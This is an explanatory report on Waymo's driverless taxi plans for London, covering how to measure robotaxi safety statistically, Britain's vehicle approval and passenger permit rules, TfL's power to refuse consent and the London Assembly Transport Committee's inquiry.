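Hendy said the DfT was considering whether to publish near misses as well. GB News' *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse* reported that witnesses had asked the Assembly committee for this. One of them, the transport researcher Nick Reed, described a "massive asymmetry" between what the companies know and what regulators know. The committee agreed about the problem and recommended comprehensive data-sharing, according to Wright's *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi'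 rollout* (2026).

Copying California's takeover reports would not solve it, though, because takeover counts are a poor measure of safety. A nervous safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car. A company can improve its figures by testing on easy roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes the testing more dangerous. In its filings, Waymo reported about one takeover per 30,000 miles in 2020 and one per 8,000 in 2021. The rate rose because Waymo had moved much more of its testing into San Francisco, not because the software had become four times worse.

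### What a safety driver changes

Supervised driving is a good way to find common faults. If the cars brake for no reason, misread a bus lane or get stuck behind parked vans, engineers will see it within a few thousand miles and can check whether the next software version does better.

Testing with a safety driver is a poor way to measure how often the cars would crash without one. Suppose the software makes a mistake that would cause a collision once every 50,000 miles, and the safety driver prevents 98% of these collisions. The cars would then have one collision every 2.5 million miles on average, so they might well have none in two million miles of testing. Without the safety driver, the same software would have about 40 collisions over that distance.

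Suppose the safety driver is tired and prevents only 90 out of 100. The collision rate rises fivefold even though the software has not changed. A low collision count in supervised testing could therefore mean good software, attentive safety drivers or both.

People find it hard to stay attentive when a system rarely needs their help. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and noticed Herzberg too late. Waymo says its London specialists often have a background in professional driving and receive rigorous training and certification, but it doesn't publish anything about how attentive they are or how often they intervene.

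Simulating what would have happened without safety drivers' takeovers is far more informative than counting the takeovers. Schwall and colleagues at Waymo did this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) for about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them supervised. The cars had touched another road user or object 18 times, and the simulations showed that they would have had 29 more contacts if safety drivers had not taken over. Waymo could publish the same analysis for London.

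Even this would not show how Londoners treat a car with an empty driver's seat. Wolmar predicts they will stand in front of the cars or put cones on them for fun. A person at the wheel probably discourages that, and pedestrians may also make eye contact with that person, who isn't driving.

### How dangerous are London's roads?

TfL recorded 95 deaths on London's roads in 2023 and 110 in 2024, with about 3,600 serious injuries in each year. The DfT estimates that motor vehicles cover roughly 20 billion miles a year in the city. That works out at about one death every 200 million miles and one serious injury every 5.6 million.

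London's death rate is low by American standards. In the cities covered by the IIHS study, a human-driven vehicle was in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. That figure counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, while the London figure counts people who died. If London's fatal collisions involve one and a half motor vehicles on average, the comparable London figure is about one per 130 million miles, or about a third of the American rate.

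Serious-injury rates look surprisingly similar. Waymo's benchmark for its American cities implies that a human driver has a crash with a serious or fatal injury about once every 4.7 million miles. The similarity is partly because "serious" has a broader meaning in Britain. It includes concussion, any fracture and any injury that leads to inpatient admission, while Waymo's American category requires an incapacitating injury, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. London records about 35 serious injuries for every death, while the American benchmarks suggest about nine. Lower speeds in London must account for some of that gap too.

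London also differs from the United States in who gets hurt on its roads. About four in five of those killed or seriously injured in London are walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, while these groups make up a little over a third of road deaths across the United States. The share is higher in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where pedestrians alone have accounted for around half of deaths in recent years, so Waymo's densest cities are closer to London than the country as a whole is. The difference in cycling is bigger. Ladkin (2025), in *Waymo cars coming to London*, accepted Waymo's safety claim for the places where it operated but objected that San Francisco is not full of cyclists as London is.

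### Does the American record carry over?

Waymo's US crash reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all match or exceed its 82% reduction for injury crashes overall. If London differed only in having more of these same encounters, Waymo's safety advantage there would stay the same or grow.

But encounters in London may differ from those in America. A car on a London high street can have cyclists on both sides and a motorcyclist filtering between the lanes. The American figures for each of these groups are also based on fewer than ten crashes. According to a machine-written summary in Open Council Network's *Transport Committee* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a professor at the University of Warwick, told the Assembly's June hearing that training data need to represent the people the cars will encounter, including their clothing and hairstyles.

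An 82% reduction in injury crashes means that Waymo's cars have 18 for every 100 that human drivers have. To lose that advantage, their crash rate relative to local drivers would have to be about five and a half times as high in London as in America. That would be a very large deterioration for a system that has trained on London's streets. The margin depends on the benchmark, however. In San Francisco, the IIHS study found a crash rate only 35% below the human one. Starting from that figure, the relative rate in London would have to be only about one and a half times as high for the advantage to disappear.

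It is harder to show that the cars would reduce deaths, because London's human drivers set a higher standard than American ones. Waymo's driverless cars have been in at least two fatal crashes in 271 million miles, or about one per 135 million. That rate looks good compared with American drivers, but it is almost the same as the estimated rate for human drivers in London. The cars could still be safer there, since other people seem to have caused both crashes, and two are far too few to establish a rate.

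The London Assembly Transport Committee was "unconvinced" that American results would necessarily apply in London. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when the cars arrived there, had told it that even the American claims were questionable. O'Malley disagrees, arguing that central San Francisco is dense and complicated enough to be a fair test and that Wayve has already proved automated driving possible in London. Wayve's demonstrations do show that it is possible, but they don't provide a crash rate, which is what the committee was asking about. Waymo's own figures imply about 182 injury crashes by June, so O'Malley is wrong to claim that nobody is getting hurt in the existing services.

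### How many miles would it take?

Suppose the cars drive $n$ miles in London without a single death. They might be very safe, or they might have been lucky. If their true rate is $\lambda$ deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none is

$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda n}$$

To be 95% confident, find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

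If the true death rate were higher than $3/n$ per mile, the cars would have less than a 5% chance of driving $n$ miles without a death. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 million miles without a death, for example, the true rate could still be as high as one per 10 million miles, or 20 times London's rate.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research organisation RAND made this argument famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the US road death rate, they calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

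Proving the cars safe in London would take more miles because the death rate there is lower, and a test fleet would cover those miles more slowly. Waymo's American cars each drive about 70,000 miles a year, so 100 of them would cover about seven million.

| Outcome | Human rate in London, per billion miles | Event-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 5 | 600 million | 86 years |
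| Serious injury | 180 | 17 million | 2.4 years |
| Any recorded injury | 1,250 | 2.4 million | 4 months |

The last row assumes about 25,000 recorded casualties of all kinds a year. With 24 cars instead of 100, each period in the table would be about four times as long. With 3,000 cars, the size of Waymo's American fleet in early 2026, the time needed to gather evidence on deaths would fall to about three years. A city would have to allow a very large fleet before it had this evidence.

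Waymo has driven far too few miles in London to show that its cars are safe there. Ordinary human drivers would have caused or suffered less than one serious injury on average over 4.5 million miles, the upper estimate of Waymo's distance so far. The lack of any reported serious injury in a self-driving Waymo in London is therefore almost no evidence of how safe the cars are, especially since a safety driver was on board throughout.

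Requiring a record with no deaths is also harsh. At Waymo's American rate so far, the cars would be in about four fatal crashes over 600 million miles, so they would almost certainly fail the test even if other people caused every crash. After a single death, the distance needed to show that the cars match human drivers rises from 600 million miles to about 950 million. The serious-injury test is more realistic, because at Waymo's American rate the cars would have roughly an 80% chance of covering 17 million miles without a serious injury, though the broader British definition of such injuries would lower that chance.

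### What can stand in for miles?

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety through test driving alone and would need other methods. The most direct is to count minor crashes, which happen often enough to measure. In a year, 100 driverless cars would cover seven million miles, over which London's human drivers would have about nine recorded injuries. If Waymo's cars did as well against London drivers as they have against American ones, they would have one or two. With three or fewer, the 95% upper limit on the cars' injury rate would fall below the human rate. Cars performing at Waymo's American level would meet that threshold about nine times out of ten.

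This is the most useful test that London could run in a reasonable time. It is slightly unfair to Waymo, which has to report small injuries that human drivers often don't. It also can't show whether the cars would reduce deaths. Minor crashes are often low-speed bumps from behind, while speed, drink and pedestrians in the dark cause many fatal ones, so a fall in minor crashes doesn't guarantee an equal fall in deaths. Near misses are even more frequent than minor crashes, but only some kinds predict crashes, and companies would have to agree on what counts as a near miss.

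Simulation can test the software directly on rare events. Police investigate every fatal collision in London in detail, so somebody could repeat Waymo's Chandler study using about 100 collisions a year. The results would show whether the software avoids the mistakes that now cause deaths in London, but not whether it makes new ones.

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with each claim tied to its supporting evidence. British railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have used safety cases for decades. For a robotaxi, the main claim might be that the car can drive safely in a certain part of London at up to 30 mph. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the car detects a pedestrian at night in time to stop, or that it stops safely when a computer fails. *Building a Credible Case for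 Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) sets out Waymo's approach, which covers the equipment, the driving behaviour and the daily running of the service.

The weakness is that the company writes the argument and chooses most of the evidence. Waymo was confident it had fixed its cars' behaviour around school buses, but most of the violations reported to the regulator came after the fix. Outsiders need to be able to test individual claims and disprove any that are false. In Britain, government testers will do some of this. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Taxis* (2026), the Vehicle Certification Agency must assess vehicles meant for commercial self-driving fleets. Wright reported that none of the prospective London operators had formally applied for a permit by mid-October.

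A good first step would be to test Waymo's claim about Harlesden. An examiner could put police tape across a closed road, at night and in rain, with and without an officer present, and record how often the car stops.

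## What approvals does a taxi with no driver need in Britain?

Waymo needed no permit in April 2026 because a licensed person sat at the wheel of each car, ready to take over. Without that person, the company needs four things from the government: approval of the car, an order exempting the car from rules that assume a driver, a formal finding that the car can drive itself, and a permit to carry passengers. The government can't grant the passenger permit in London unless Transport for London consents.

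### Why the April tests needed no permit

A company can test any level of automation on any British road, without a permit or bond, if it meets three legal conditions listed in the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice*. Somebody must be ready, able and willing to take control, and the vehicle must be roadworthy and insured. Connick (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, told the London Assembly Transport Committee that the person ready to take control must also hold the right category of driving licence. Connick is a deputy director of the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government unit that handles self-driving policy.

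The rest of the code is guidance. Companies should write a safety case before they start, inform the centre, and talk to the police and road authorities. They should also consider putting a second safety driver in the car. Ignoring this advice isn't an offence in itself, but a court could take it into account after a crash. Waymo began its self-driving tests under the November 2023 version. The update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) shows that the government simplified the parts about safety drivers on 24 June 2026.

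The Waymo cars on London's streets are legally ordinary cars. The person at the wheel is the driver and is responsible if the car runs a red light or has a collision, even if the software is steering at the time.

The code allows the safety driver to be outside the vehicle, but Waymo couldn't use this to empty the front seat without new approval, because a remote safety driver has to be able to take control and Waymo's remote assistance staff can't steer or brake. The code also doesn't by itself let a company carry paying passengers. Until May 2026, trials with paying passengers needed an ordinary taxi, minicab or bus licence. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 now offers a second route, because its permits can also cover trials with a safety driver. Uber and Wayve used private hire licensing for their supervised cars.

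### Approving the car and exempting it from the rules

The government calls driverless operation "piloting", to distinguish it from "trialling" with a safety driver. The main rules are in the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, published in March 2026. A car that needs a person to monitor its driving doesn't qualify.

Two agencies of the DfT do most of the checking. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) normally approves new car models before manufacturers sell them. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs driving tests and polices lorry and bus operators. Both expect long discussions with a company before it applies.

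The car first needs the approval that any car needs before registration. This can cover a whole model or a single vehicle, and Waymo would have to agree with the VCA which route suits a left-hand-drive Jaguar fitted with its equipment. Waymo's Jaguars have a driver's seat and manual controls. Vehicles with neither are unlikely to be approved, because nobody has yet adapted the approval rules to them.

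The next approval is a vehicle special order, which exempts a vehicle from some of Britain's rules on how vehicles are built and used. These rules date from 1986, and a driverless car can't comply with all of them. The government expects every applicant to need an exemption from regulation 107, which bans leaving a vehicle unattended on a road unless the engine is off and the parking brake is on. Without that exemption, a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel would break the rule for the whole journey.

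To get the order, the company has to name each rule it can't meet, explain why, and show what it will do instead to keep people safe. The VCA issues the order on behalf of the Transport Secretary, who has the final say and can refuse.

The order covers individual cars, identified by their registration or chassis numbers. One of its conditions requires the company to tell the VCA about certain hardware and software changes before making them. This could be awkward for Waymo, which corrects faults by updating the software of its whole fleet. But an update in America failed to stop its cars passing school buses, which is a good reason to let the regulator look at changes first.

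### Who checks what

| What the government needs to know | Who checks | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system drive safely and lawfully by itself? | VCA | Safety case, audit of the company's procedures, spot tests |
| Can it resist hacking and take software updates safely? | VCA | Assessment based on United Nations vehicle rules |
| Can the company run the fleet? | VCA, with DVSA checking staff and site security | Maintenance, insurance and incident plans, followed by a visit |
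| Can it look after passengers? | DVSA | Operating, safety and accessibility plans, site visit, vehicle inspection |

The VCA examines the driving system in three ways. It audits the company's safety management system, which is the set of procedures staff use to find hazards, judge how serious they are and fix them. It then reviews the safety case and the evidence for each claim. Finally, it runs its own tests on roads, on a track and in simulation to check the company's results. These could include a test with police tape, which is needed after Waymo's Harlesden incident.

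The two agencies have also adapted the framework that examiners use to test learner drivers and will apply it to these cars, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). This is a sensible addition, since most of the other evidence comes from the applicant. An examiner can watch how a car behaves at a zebra crossing without relying on the company's account. But a driving test is short and will rarely include the unusual events that cause serious crashes.

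Remote staff may only advise the car. Waymo's normal arrangement meets that condition, though the company might have to explain its procedure for prompting a stopped car to move onto a hard shoulder. It would also have to give figures for the connection's delay, capacity and coverage, and show what the car does when the connection fails. The government has set no maximum delay, but it requires applicants to describe where their remote staff work. Waymo would therefore have to tell officials who will be advising its London cars and from which country, which it didn't tell Senator Markey.

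### Listing the car as self-driving

The special order makes it legal to run the car with nobody at the wheel. Listing is a separate step under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The Transport Secretary lists a vehicle after concluding that it can drive itself safely and legally in at least some circumstances.

A car counts as "driving itself" only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. Another government *Code of Practice*, on more complex trials, explains that a test car that needs a watchful safety driver doesn't meet this definition, however well it drives. Waymo could use the same evidence for both the special order and listing.

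The government can limit a listing to the system's operational design domain, such as named streets or weather without snow. Once a car is listed, its keeper can register it as self-driving. Listing also changes who pays after a crash.

### The safety standard

The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must also be free from unreasonable risk, whether from a broken part or from a situation its designers didn't plan for.

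Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver, but a competent and careful driver is safer than average. The company's American figure of 82% fewer injury crashes therefore doesn't directly show that its cars meet the British standard. But even if careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's rate would be 64% below theirs. Waymo would fall short only if careful drivers' rate were less than 18% of the average.

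The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, considered three safety standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who answered their consultation wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The Commissions left the choice to ministers. Under the 2024 Act, the government must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and for safer roads overall.

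In June 2026 the DfT published a draft Statement of Safety Principles to guide decisions once the full Act applies. The draft proposed a safety standard equal to that of a careful and competent driver, and no higher. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard or found a way to measure one, and that asking for more than a draft United Nations regulation requires would delay cars that could save lives.

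The first of these arguments is weak, because the department's own call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent" either. People in its public workshops found the phrase ambiguous. The argument about delay is better, but it depends on how much safer the cars turn out to be. Some respondents thought the standard too low for a machine that never gets tired, and the research group DG Cities found that a higher one could greatly increase public support. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete test for lane-keeping systems, which would have to match a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

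The draft's ten principles describe how a car should behave. For example, it should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, act predictably, stay within the limits of its design and respond safely to the emergency services.

An examiner can judge how a car behaves without waiting for a crash, which is a clear advantage over counting crashes. The investigation into the Santa Monica collision is mainly about whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared, and an examiner can check for that kind of caution on any street.

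The tenth principle could matter most to Waymo. Under this principle, comparisons with human drivers should use similar places and circumstances, and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's published crash comparison meets neither condition, because it uses average drivers in five American areas. The company could still submit it, but would also need evidence from Britain.

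Some people asked for a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department refused, partly because small pilots wouldn't produce enough data to show whether a company had met it. That is certainly true of deaths, but 100 driverless cars could probably produce enough data on minor injuries for a useful comparison with average London drivers in about a year. A comparison with careful drivers would take longer, because they have fewer crashes. None of this data can exist until the first driverless cars have run, so a numerical target would suit later reviews better than the first approval.

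The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles invited responses until 9 September 2026, and no final statement had appeared by early December. This needn't delay Waymo, because pilots already have to meet the "competent and careful" standard under the March rules.

### The permit to carry passengers

With the first three approvals, Waymo could legally run empty cars. To sell rides, it also needs an APS permit under Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. While a company runs a service under the permit, the law doesn't treat its cars as taxis, private hire vehicles or buses, so the rules written for human drivers don't apply.

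Regulations allowing applications took effect on 15 May 2026, and ministers announced the opening a week later in *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026). Waymo's Ben Loewenstein said at the time that the company was working closely with the DfT and TfL and hoped to join the scheme. Applications are free for now.

DVSA handles the applications. Its online form, *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit*, includes sections on finance, safeguarding, data, accessibility and the company's discussions with local bodies. DVSA can assess these while the VCA is still examining the car, which should save time.

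Applicants must also be of "good repute", and DVSA may consider whether another authority, in Britain or abroad, has changed, suspended or withdrawn their licences. DVSA could therefore consider California's decision in November to bar Waymo from the state's freeways, even if the company plans to use only ordinary streets in London.

Before granting a permit, DVSA must consult any emergency services and traffic authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially. Most London streets belong to the boroughs, so several of them may be able to object or suggest conditions, but they have no veto. DVSA must also consider whether the service would help people learn how to design such services for older and disabled passengers.

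### Six weeks to say yes or no

TfL can veto a driverless taxi service in London. Section 85 of the Act covers any service that would need a taxi or private hire licence if a person were driving, and the government can't permit one without the consent of the licensing authority, which in London is TfL.

DVSA has to request consent in writing. TfL then has six weeks, and the day of the request counts as the first day, so a request made on a Monday runs out at the end of a Sunday. There are four possible outcomes:

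| What TfL does within six weeks | Result |
|---|---|
| Consents | DVSA may grant the permit, but doesn't have to |
| Refuses and gives written reasons | DVSA can't grant the permit |
| Refuses without written reasons | The law treats TfL as having consented |
| Doesn't answer | The law treats TfL as having consented |

Accounts differ on whether TfL can also attach conditions. The government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), describes the authority's decision as a "binary" yes or no, while one law firm says in its summary that authorities may impose conditions. The Act supports the government's reading. Section 85 lets a licensing authority give or refuse consent and mentions no other option. Under section 82, conditions are part of the permit, which only the national authority can grant.

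A reply such as "yes, but only 50 cars" would therefore be risky. DVSA might treat it as a refusal, or as no decision, which the law would count as consent with no limit. If TfL wants a limit of 50 cars, it should persuade the company to put that number in the application before DVSA makes its formal request. Talks before that request have no time limit, and TfL has a good deal of influence in them because a company that ignores its wishes can expect a refusal.

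The Act doesn't list grounds for refusal, but the guidance suggests some, such as local transport policy, the number of cars and what they do between journeys. TfL doesn't have to judge whether a car can drive itself safely, because that is up to the VCA and DVSA. There is no specific right of appeal if TfL refuses. A company could use TfL's complaints procedure or ask for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. TfL's written reasons would be important evidence in that review.

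Consent covers the service described in the application. If Waymo later wanted to add cars, DVSA would have to ask TfL again. To restrict or suspend the service after a crash, DVSA would only have to notify TfL and consider its comments. TfL cannot withdraw its consent under section 85.

The rule also applies only where a service carries passengers. A service that took people from London to Watford would need the consent of Watford's licensing authority too, but an empty car could drive to a depot there without it.

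The London Assembly Transport Committee wants TfL to have full licensing power. In reply to the committee's questions, Connick said the Law Commissions had recommended a national system for consistency and because existing licences suit driverless vehicles badly. Connick added that the government had no plans to change that system. A national body is better placed to assess software, since it would be wasteful for every council to assess the same car. That is a weaker reason for denying TfL the power to set local conditions, such as where cars may wait.

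### The Lords committee

The permit regulations became law without a vote, under a procedure in which regulations stand unless either House of Parliament objects. They took effect on 15 May 2026. On 19 May, the Lords committee that examines such regulations drew them to the "special attention" of the House, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026). The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *2nd Report* (2026) followed on 22 May, the day ministers announced that applications were open.

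The committee does this when it thinks peers should consider something about the regulations, such as an important policy question or a poor explanation from the department. The committee can't block the regulations. DVSA was still accepting applications in late November.

The regulations cover matters such as renewing, suspending and withdrawing permits, but not how DVSA should decide an application. That is in guidance, which ministers can rewrite without going back to Parliament. This makes it easy to change the guidance as they learn from the first pilots, but peers have reason to question it, because the most important tests a company has to pass have had little parliamentary scrutiny.

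### What a company must report

Companies running driverless pilots have much stricter reporting duties than those testing with a safety driver. Under the special order, a company must send a first report within 24 hours of learning about a serious safety event and a fuller one within 30 days. The order lists these events, which include collisions and traffic offences. The company must also report hacking within 72 hours and send regular reports at intervals the government sets for each pilot.

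The permit has its own 24-hour reporting rule, which covers all collisions, injuries that need medical attention, fires, failures of safety-critical parts and threats to passengers' safety. It also covers events that did no harm but could reasonably have led to a crash. Less serious events, such as a parking fine or a car that fails to reach a safe stop, must be reported "without unreasonable delay". So must anything likely to attract bad publicity, which would include a driverless car going through police tape even if it put nobody in danger.

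These reports would give regulators much more of the information companies have, but the public wouldn't automatically see them. The DfT intends to publish some information and will ask companies to sign a data-sharing agreement, which may allow publication where there is a public interest. The 2024 Act also requires permit holders to publish reports on their services, especially on how they protect passengers and meet the needs of older and disabled people, but it doesn't specifically require them to publish near misses.

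Permits can last up to five years, the same as a minicab operator's licence. The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) confirmed that the first ones will last only about 12 to 18 months. Of the 137 people and organisations that answered a question about shorter first permits, 63% were in favour. A company can apply to renew between six and two months before its permit ends, and the permit stays valid while DVSA decides. With a 12-month permit, Waymo could have to start preparing its renewal after a few months of service.

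### Who pays after a crash?

Under the 2018 Act, an insurer has to pay when a listed car it covers causes an accident while driving itself. Companies in the pilot scheme must have a policy that covers such accidents. A cyclist hit by a driverless Waymo wouldn't need to find out whether a sensor, a line of code or a bad map was to blame. The insurer would settle the claim and could then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

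The cyclist would still have to show that the car caused the accident. A driver who ran into the back of a properly stopped Waymo would have no claim under this rule. Passengers are not responsible for how the car drives.

Waymo's current London cars fall outside this system because they still have drivers. The motorcyclist hit on the Old Kent Road in June would have to claim in the ordinary way, by showing that the person at the wheel was at fault.

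During the pilots, police and councils will enforce traffic law as usual. For illegal parking or driving in a bus lane, a council can send a penalty charge to the car's registered keeper. It is less clear how this would work for careless driving, an offence that only a driver can commit. DVSA could suspend the permit, and the government could cancel the special order, but neither is a prosecution.

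### What changes in late 2027

The government plans to bring the rest of the 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027. Authorisation will then replace listing, and the law will make named companies answerable for the driving. One company, probably the developer, will have to make sure the car keeps meeting the safety standard. When nobody is in the driving seat, a licensed operator will be responsible for maintenance and for dealing with problems on the road. Waymo could take on both jobs or share them with a partner such as Moove.

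Authorised cars' traffic offences will lead to civil penalties, which should solve much of the problem of having no driver to penalise. A regulator will monitor the cars in use, independent investigators will be able to examine incidents, and the Transport Secretary will have to report every year on how safely the cars perform. The APS permit will remain, but it will mainly cover passenger matters and in practice become compulsory for driverless services.

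According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*, new restrictions on how companies advertise automated driving will apply sooner, from 7 January 2027, apparently to stop them from passing off driver-assistance features as self-driving.

If Waymo received a 12-month permit in January 2027, the permit would expire in January 2028, after the planned switch to authorisation. The company would probably need to satisfy the new rules while running its first London service under the old ones.

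## How does London decide whether to allow driverless taxis?

TfL can stop any driverless taxi service in London by refusing consent, but it has not yet had to decide. No company had applied for a permit by mid-October 2026. By early December, TfL had apparently still not published its promised guidance on how it would judge applications. The government, the Mayor and the London Assembly disagree about whether a single decision to grant or refuse consent gives the city enough control.

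### What TfL controls

TfL's power over a self-driving car depends on how the car is used. It has no say over test cars without passengers. It licenses passenger services with a driver at the wheel, such as Uber and Wayve's, but it can only give or refuse consent for services with nobody at the wheel. Andy Lord, TfL's commissioner, confirmed in *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis* that a driverless vehicle delivering shopping or takeaway food would not need TfL's approval.

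TfL's leaders described these powers differently in the spring. Lord told the Assembly's Transport Committee in March that driverless cars "would have to meet our current private hire regulatory requirements" and that none could do so, according to OnLondon's *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord*. Seb Dance, the deputy mayor for transport, also said any paid service would come under TfL's existing taxi and minicab scheme, as quoted in TaxiPoint's *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing standards*.

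That is wrong, because under the Automated Vehicles Act the minicab rules don't apply to a service with an APS permit. TfL's strategy director, Christina Calderato, later correctly told the committee that TfL cannot put conditions on a permit it doesn't issue, and that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". Lord and Dance spoke a few days before the government published its guidance for local authorities, which may explain some of the confusion, but the Act was already almost two years old.

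### Who should have the power?

The DfT defends the national permit by arguing that it provides consistency and that driverless cars don't fit the existing licences. Connick illustrated the second point by comparing car clubs, which rent out cars for customers to drive, with minicabs, which come with a driver. A car that arrives empty and takes the customer to an address could count as either. The department will keep the arrangement under review as services grow.

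Ministers also want the industry for economic reasons. Simon Lightwood, the roads and buses minister, called self-driving vehicles "a transformative opportunity" in May, and the DfT expects the pilot scheme to support thousands of jobs. But the government has since changed, and Wright reported in October that Andy Burnham's team seemed uneasy about the speed of the rollout, which Keir Starmer's government had strongly supported. Wright also thought Burnham, who favours devolution, might be open to giving London more power.

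Lord mainly objects that the DfT could end up with more control over driverless taxis than TfL, "cutting across" powers London already has. Lord also wants TfL to be able to enforce rules on these vehicles and recover the cost. DVSA enforces the rules under the present system, but TfL would still have to deal with the effects on its roads.

Lord is also concerned about traffic. Highways News' *TfL warns robotaxis must not increase capital's traffic* (2026) reported that Lord would allow driverless cars only if they didn't increase congestion. The article's quotes from Lord were milder, saying that there were "significant safety benefits" and that TfL had to balance them against the risk of more congestion. Lord had told the Transport Committee "We don't know yet" about the safety effects.

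In a written answer that TaxiPoint dated to 4 December 2025, the Mayor, Sadiq Khan, said consent would depend on whether an application supported his transport strategy, and that the technology must not come "at the expense of jobs and livelihoods". By November 2026, Khan was lobbying for TfL to have more powers over automated vehicles and had suggested capping their number, according to a Guardian report that EconoTimes summarised. He gave no figure for the cap.

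A cap would treat robotaxis more strictly than the minicabs they compete with. London has about 130,000 registered minicabs, and the government has not acted to limit them, although Lord told the committee that the number was becoming "unsustainable". A cap may still be practical, because it is easier to limit a fleet before it exists than to shrink it later. But it would also protect existing companies. Liam Griffin, chief executive of the minicab firm Addison Lee, has called for a limit on robotaxi permits, at least at first.

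Wright reported in *How will ‘robotaxis’ work in London?* that Wayve promised the committee "dozens, not hundreds" of cars, in selected boroughs. Wayve's Sarah Gates said the cars could serve parts of outer London where people struggle to get a ride. Waymo's Ben Loewenstein argued that cars that always kept to the speed limit would calm the traffic around them.

BusinessLDN (2026), which represents London businesses, called for a "clear, proportionate and predictable route to market" and described the role of the Mayor and TfL as decisive. The IWGB, a union with many minicab drivers among its members, wants Khan to refuse driverless taxis altogether. The union says in its petition, *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026), that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has already stopped a rollout there.

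### Does the Mayor's strategy favour yes or no?

TfL will probably base its decision mainly on the strategy. Khan wants to end deaths and serious injuries from collisions on London's streets by 2041, and he wants people to make 80% of their trips on foot, by bicycle or by public transport. Other aims include cleaner air, lower carbon emissions and less congestion.

These aims could support either allowing robotaxis or refusing them. If robotaxis crash as rarely in London as in America, they would help with the first aim. But taxi rides don't count towards the 80% target, so robotaxis would make it harder to reach if they drew people away from buses. TfL (2025) also said it would take part in trials of self-driving vehicles where there was a business case and funding.

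The small size of the service makes the test harder to apply. A few dozen cars in a city of nine million people could not measurably change how Londoners travel or how many of them die on the roads, so TfL will have little reason to refuse a pilot on either ground if it considers only the pilot's own effects. It could instead judge the pilot as the first step towards a fleet of thousands, but it would then have to rely on forecasts, and the pilot is supposed to provide the evidence for those forecasts.

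Glenn Lyons, a professor of future mobility at the University of the West of England, thinks safety is too narrow a question. Lyons warns that cities might make robotaxis safer by restricting everyone else, for example with American-style jaywalking rules. TfL could guard against this by asking applicants to show that their cars can operate without Londoners having to change their habits.

### The Transport Committee's inquiry

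The committee that examined this is cross-party. Its chair, Caroline Russell, is a Green, and the nine members at the June hearing with the operators included four from Labour, two Conservatives, a Liberal Democrat and a member of Reform UK. The committee can question TfL and make recommendations, but TfL doesn't have to follow them.

It held three public hearings on driverless taxis:

| Date in 2026 | Main witnesses |
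|---|---|
| 9 June | Thomas Ableman, formerly TfL's director for strategy and innovation; the academics Jack Stilgoe and Glenn Lyons; Nick Reed, a transport researcher |
| 24 June | Waymo, Wayve and Freenow; Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick; disability and cycling groups |
| 14 July | Christina Calderato and Danny Price of TfL |

The London Assembly said in August that the committee had also heard from taxi and minicab representatives and from experts on San Francisco and Oslo. BusinessLDN and the DfT sent written evidence.

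Ableman told the committee that if the technology became much cheaper, London could have far more robotaxis than operators are now proposing, which would be both a bigger opportunity and a bigger threat. Ableman suggested following Oslo, where the public transport network was buying small self-driving vehicles to connect thinly populated suburbs with transport hubs.

The committee published its report on 12 October (London Assembly, *DfT v TfL*, 2026). It said it had not heard enough evidence to conclude that London should welcome driverless taxis, which puts the burden of proof on the companies. The committee did not find that the cars would do more harm than good, and much of its case rests on how little anyone knows about their likely effects in London.

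Under the present system, the committee recommends that, before TfL consents, it should require companies to meet strict safety standards, share comprehensive data and monitor the miles their cars drive empty. TfL should also ask for clear plans for working with the emergency services, protecting passengers and serving disabled people. The committee also wants help for drivers who lose work.

These are reasonable things to ask for, but TfL would struggle to enforce them. A company could promise to share its data, win consent and then share very little. TfL couldn't withdraw its consent, so it would have to persuade DVSA to act.

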